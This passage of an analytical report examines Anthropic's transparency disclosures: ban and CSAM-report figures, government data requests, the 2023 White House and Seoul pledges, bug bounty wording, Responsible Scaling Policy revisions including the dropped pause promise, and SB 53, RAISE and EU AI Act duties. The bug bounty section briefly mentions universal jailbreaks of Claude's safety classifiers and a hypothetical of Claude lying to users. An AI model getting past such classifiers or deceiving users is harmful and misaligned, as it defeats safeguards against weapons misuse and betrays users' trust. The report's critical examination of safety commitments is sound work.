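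A ban count doesn't show how much harm anyone did. Anthropic's threat intelligence reports give some idea of the harm by describing individual cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers a case in Mali, where a single subscriber used Claude to build a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic assessed that the subscriber was a consultant working with the state intelligence service. In the Hub's figures, banning this person would count the same as banning one spam account. Anthropic makes these attributions itself, and because it chooses which cases to publish, the reports can't show how common serious misuse is.

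Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported from the filing that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Total revenue for those months was $33.242 billion, so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and the rule-breakers can't all have been using free accounts.

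This estimate is no easier to match to the 11.4 million bans, because it runs to the end of September and includes customers whose access Anthropic limited without ending it. It may also include money they paid for legitimate use. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which gives the estimate some credibility, but the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy. Anthropic says the estimate may change as its monitoring improves.

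Anthropic also told investors that it had expanded its enforcement systems in August and September, and that some banned users may return on new accounts. Both could raise the next ban figure.

### Child safety reports

Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews reports and sends them to the police. Anthropic detects CSAM mainly by hash matching. Software turns each uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM images. Hash matching can't find new material, because its hash isn't in any database yet. To detect new material, Anthropic uses a classifier, a machine-learning system that analyzes the image itself.

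Classifiers are a recent addition. In August 2025 Anthropic still mentioned only hash matching of known material on the Hub, and the first mention of classifiers is in the January 2026 version. The totals rose over the same period:

| Half-year | Reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content |
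| January–June 2026 | 15,079 reports |

The early figures are consistent with another Anthropic document, which also refers to the company's child safety pledge with the non-profit Thorn. Anthropic reports 859 images there for 15 April 2024 to 31 March 2025. Subtracting the 421 from late 2024 leaves 438 for the other five and a half months, a similar monthly rate.

The last row of the table uses a different unit. OpenAI explains in its child safety report that a company can file several reports about the same user or image, and can add supplemental reports later. The difference may be small in practice. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for early 2026. But Anthropic may file its reports differently, so the threefold rise from late 2025 is only approximate.

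In the breakdown for early 2026, hash matching accounts for 12,614 reports and the classifier for 2,018. Another 193 concern grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor. These add up to 14,825, 254 short of the stated total of 15,079. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, which is less than 2% of the total and doesn't affect the trend. Supplemental reports might account for it, but that is a guess.

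The breakdown shows that new detection technology can't be the main reason for the rise. The classifier produced only about 13% of the reports in early 2026, and hash matching alone produced two and a half times the total for late 2025. Claude may have had more users, or they may have uploaded more images. Anthropic may also have scanned more of its products or compared images against larger databases. A change in the number of reports therefore doesn't show whether abuse became more or less common among Claude users.

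The figures cover Anthropic's own services. Companies that offer Claude through their own platforms do their own screening, so these totals exclude what they find. Anthropic also gives no error rate for the classifier, which matters because a false match could bring an innocent person to police attention.

OpenAI's total for early 2026 is more than eight times Anthropic's. Readers can infer little from this about which company is better at detection without knowing how many users or uploaded images each has. OpenAI's page has no total for banned accounts, so Anthropic discloses more there.

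### Government requests for user data

Anthropic publishes its figures on government requests in separate reports and divides them by type:

- Content requests are legal demands for what users typed and what Claude answered. In the US, this could be a search warrant.
- Non-content requests ask for basic account details such as a name or email address, often by subpoena.
- Emergency requests concern a danger of death or serious injury.
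- Preservation requests ask Anthropic to keep data while an agency obtains the legal papers to demand it. They don't oblige Anthropic to hand anything over.

The numbers are small. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic reported one non-content request, to which it provided no data. For the next half-year Anthropic reported none of any kind. The first substantial figures are for late 2025, and they are still far below OpenAI's for the same months:

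| July–December 2025 | Anthropic: requests | Anthropic: data provided | OpenAI: requests | OpenAI: data provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 2 | 75 | 62 |
| Non-content | 20 | 7 | 224 | 146 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Anthropic provided data in 9 of 22 cases, or 41%, and OpenAI in 209 of 309, or 68%. (Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, which are not in the table.) This difference is not enough to conclude that Anthropic protects its users better. Anthropic says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad or legally deficient, but it doesn't say how many it rejected of the 13 that produced no data. In some cases it may have had no matching account. It also received so few requests that two or three different outcomes would noticeably change its percentage.

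Anthropic's figure of 55 accounts under non-content requests is not comparable with OpenAI's 307. Anthropic counts accounts for each type of request, including types for which it provided no data, while OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed.

OpenAI's experience suggests that Anthropic will receive more requests over time. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's July 2026 update had no figure for early 2026 to compare with OpenAI's, because its request reports lag by six months.

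The companies report US national security requests separately and only in ranges. Anthropic reports 0–99 for the whole of 2024 and publishes this figure with a one-year delay. OpenAI reports 0–249 for the second half of 2025. Both ranges start at zero, so neither shows whether the company received any requests.

Anthropic says it notifies users when a government asks for their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. It also encourages agencies to approach its business customers directly. Those requests never reach Anthropic, so they don't appear in its figures, even when they seek conversations with Claude.

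## Checking the commitments and legal duties

The Voluntary Commitments page is harder to check than the rest of the Hub because it has few numbers. In the "Related Commitments" lines of the July 2026 version, Anthropic names nine sets of pledges. Two of them, the Trusted Tech Alliance and a set from New Delhi, were not listed in August 2025. These lines are imprecise. For example, the G7's code of conduct has 11 commitments and is listed under 13 passages, but Anthropic never says which of the 11 each passage is meant to meet.

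### The 2023 White House pledges

Anthropic and six other companies made eight pledges to the White House in July 2023. In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the pledges were no longer on the Hub. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that this "isn't a change in substance" and that the company still followed them, People of Color in Tech reported. *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, All Global News' repost of a TechCrunch article, includes a longer statement in which Anthropic says that the page's text still reflects its work on the pledges and that it will "add a section directly citing where our progress aligns".

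By 28 August 2025 Anthropic had put the pledges back, as the fourth of eight items in the list at the foot of the page. Neither that version nor the one from July 2026 has the promised section or a tag for these pledges. The removal didn't cause the missing tags, because the copy labelled November 2024 listed the pledges but had nothing tagged with them. It is unclear whether the pledges were still on the list in July 2026, and the lack of tags doesn't show either way.

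A reader can still match the pledges to the page by hand. Using the July 2026 text, the result is roughly this:

| White House pledge | Closest passage | What Anthropic says there |
|---|---|---|
| Test models, also with outsiders | Internal and External Risk Assessments | Names the UK and US institutes and METR |
| Share information on risks | Information Sharing on Risks | Co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group |
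| Protect model weights, also from insiders | Cybersecurity During External Testing | Two people must approve access; nothing on insiders |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Post-Deployment Monitoring | Runs bug bounties |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Transparency of AI Generation | Claude's output is text-based |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks | Public Report on AI Systems | Publishes system cards and Risk Reports |
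| Study societal risks such as bias | Public Benefit Research and Support | Studies discriminatory outputs |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Public Benefit Research and Support | Funds health and education work |

Anthropic was mostly right that the text covers the pledges. The match is weakest on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would need them to copy the model.

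The pledges also have a conditional end date. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for companies that joined that September, says the signatories intend to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, although the Midas Project said the pledges had no time limit. Laws in California and the EU now cover testing and public reporting, but not all eight subjects, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that the whole set has lapsed.

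### An outside score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. Anthropic met 24, or 80%. Only OpenAI met more, with 25. The average was 53%.

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to get the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. It did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which went only to Google and Inflection, or the point for helping citizens understand AI, which no company got.

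Four of Anthropic's 24 points are for watermarking. Many companies got these without doing anything, because their models didn't produce audio or images, and Anthropic was probably one of them. Without watermarking, Anthropic scores 20 out of 26, or 77%, so these points make little difference to its percentage.

A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. The 80% score therefore shows how much Anthropic had disclosed shortly before the Hub opened, but is weak evidence that Anthropic kept its commitments. Two scorers working separately agreed on about three quarters of the initial scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

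The researchers recommend that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they did about each part of it. Anthropic's page has most of the information needed for such a report, but readers have to assemble it themselves.

### Reports that lead back to the Hub

The OECD runs a separate reporting system for the G7 code, but Anthropic's April 2025 report is of little use as a second source. An official who looks it up to check a G7 tag on the Hub will find that 36 of its 39 answers refer the reader back to the Hub.

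The answers are sometimes worse than circular. One question asked how often Anthropic reviews its security measures and whether it has an insider threat detection programme. Anthropic cited a passage on the Hub called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In the closest available copy, labelled November 2024, the text under that heading mentions "regular" reviews without giving an interval and includes nothing about insiders. By July 2026, the heading no longer included the words "Insider Threat". In October 2024, however, Anthropic had listed "a structured insider threat program" among the security plans on its RSP page.

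One of the three answers that don't mention the Hub is more informative. In it, Anthropic says all staff get security and privacy training when they join, confirm the policies every year, and learn about the RSP during onboarding.

The same thing happened with a private assessor. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies that keep their whistleblowing policy private to explain why. Anthropic pointed to "post deployment monitoring" on the Hub and said it expected to share more soon. That passage lists three channels through which employees can raise concerns, but it gives no reason for keeping the policy private. Anthropic has since shared more, and its RSP page now links to the policy on reporting RSP violations, which it updated in March 2026.

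### A change in the bug bounty

A difference in wording between two versions of the page doesn't always mean that a practice has changed. The bug bounty, under which Anthropic pays outsiders for finding flaws, is a good example:

| Version | What the bounties cover, besides ordinary security flaws |
|---|---|
| Labelled November 2024 | "model safety issues" |
| August 2025 | vulnerabilities "in our models" |
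| July 2026 | vulnerabilities "in our classifier systems" |

Read literally, the July 2026 text covers someone who gets past the classifier that blocks bioweapons questions, but not someone who finds that Claude lies to users. Anthropic gives an email address for reporting other safety problems but mentions no reward.

The apparent cut may only be a more accurate description. In May 2025, three months before the "in our models" version, Anthropic launched a bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its classifiers, meaning methods that get past them on many different questions. The July 2026 text also contains the word "including", so there may be other programmes. Anthropic dropped the word "private", which suggests that it may have opened the bounties to more people. Anyone planning to report a flaw can find the current terms on HackerOne, the platform that runs the bounties.

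Anthropic used to say that outside evaluators tested its models with "zero data retention" settings, so that Anthropic stored none of the content. In July 2026, it added the qualifier "when eligible".

### The Seoul commitments and the promise to pause

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish a safety framework. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

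On the Hub, Anthropic tags five passages with these commitments, starting with the one on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether the RSP still fits them depends on the version:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Testing interval goes from three months to six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold for state programmes; research automation split into two levels |
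| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated research; public Risk Reports must show where text is missing |

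Anthropic logs these changes on its RSP page, which makes the RSP much easier to follow than the Hub. The log includes some admissions, such as Anthropic's disclosure with version 2.0 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from the time, objected that even the six-month interval was loose, because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

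With version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it released its first model under ASL-3.

The biggest change came in version 3.0, which dropped the original policy's requirement that Anthropic "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original passage. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide part on its own.

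The reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism).

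Critics thought Anthropic was dropping a promise as it became expensive to keep. The Center for AI Safety described the change as part of a trend of AI companies weakening their commitments as profit incentives grow, in AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

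One defence is that the promise was never as firm as people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the RSP, and that the old text warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post disputes that staff had presented the policy this way, saying they had discussed it with Anthropic employees for years and never heard that it depended on other companies.

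The old policy contained the warning, so the defence has some merit. But Anthropic gave up the promise before the situation it fears, a careful developer pausing while others race ahead, had occurred. It writes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In return, readers got Risk Reports and roadmaps of safety goals, both introduced in version 3.0. Without the Risk Reports, METR would have had much less to review. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments" but that it will publicly grade its progress on them. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two. Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause if it sees fit.

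The Seoul text asks for a promise to pause, not just the freedom to do so. Anthropic could answer that Seoul lets each company set its own thresholds, or that the extreme case is covered by a separate set of commitments in the RSP, which apply if competitors do the same. On the Hub, it makes neither argument and doesn't disclose that the promise to pause is gone. It says only that it updated the RSP in February 2026 "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk", and it keeps the Seoul tag on the passage.

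Anthropic dated that text 23 July 2026. By then it had published four more versions of the RSP, two of which changed a capability threshold. To interpret a claim in a model report that a model is below a threshold, the reader therefore needs to know which version was in force.

### What the law requires

Three laws matter most for what Anthropic must publish about its models:

| Law | What the company must publish | Position in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Anthropic's document |
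|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | In force since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF); system cards |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably the FCF |
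| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A summary of training data | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Training data summary; probably the FCF for the rest |

On the Hub, Anthropic names only SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" as the purpose of the FCF, so the last two rows are partly guesswork. Anthropic probably also wrote the FCF to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it has signed. The FCF covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are almost exactly the four risks in the EU code, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation.

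SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law lets companies put this information in a system card. The Hub's model reports would be a poor substitute because they can lag weeks behind a release.

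SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and with good reason. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it should cover the Hub too. This gives readers more reason to trust what Anthropic writes there about risks such as biological weapons than what it writes about even-handedness or election banners. However, the ban's effect depends on whether the attorney general can find out that a statement is false.

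Some of the information that would help with these checks is not public. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the office will publish only anonymous, combined summaries, starting in 2027. New York will require reports within 72 hours. Under the EU's rules, most of the technical documentation goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. The public gets the training data summary that AIAL graded.

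### How the FCF differs from the RSP

The two documents overlap but use different definitions of catastrophic risk. In SB 53, it is a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the RSP, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and says it deals with legal definitions in separate documents. An attack on a hospital network that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under the RSP.

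They also differ in the risks they cover. The FCF covers cyberattacks, but the RSP has no separate threshold for them. The RSP has a threshold for automating research, which Anthropic does not list among the FCF's risks on the Hub.

The RSP and the FCF differ most in what happens if Anthropic breaks them. Anthropic can rewrite the RSP when it likes, as it did five times between February and July 2026, and no regulator is responsible for holding it to the old text. California can fine Anthropic if it fails to follow the FCF. The FCF is therefore the better place to start for someone who wants to know what Anthropic is obliged to do, although the RSP gets far more attention from the press and critics.

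### The law Anthropic asked for

In July 2025, almost three months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law. The two are very similar. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, allow them to withhold sensitive details, make it illegal to lie about compliance, and rely on civil penalties. Anthropic had been voluntarily doing most of what its proposal required, so the proposal would have required it to change little. It later endorsed SB 53.

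Anthropic's proposal was stricter than SB 53 in some ways and more lenient in others. It suggested that the rules could start at about $100 million in annual revenue, which would have covered more companies than California's $500 million threshold. But it would have given companies 30 days to correct a violation before any penalty, which SB 53 does not do. California also added the incident reports and a requirement that companies regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

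Neither text requires an independent audit. METR could examine the August Risk Report because Anthropic had adopted a policy of outside review and gave METR access. SB 53 does not prevent Anthropic from ending that arrangement.
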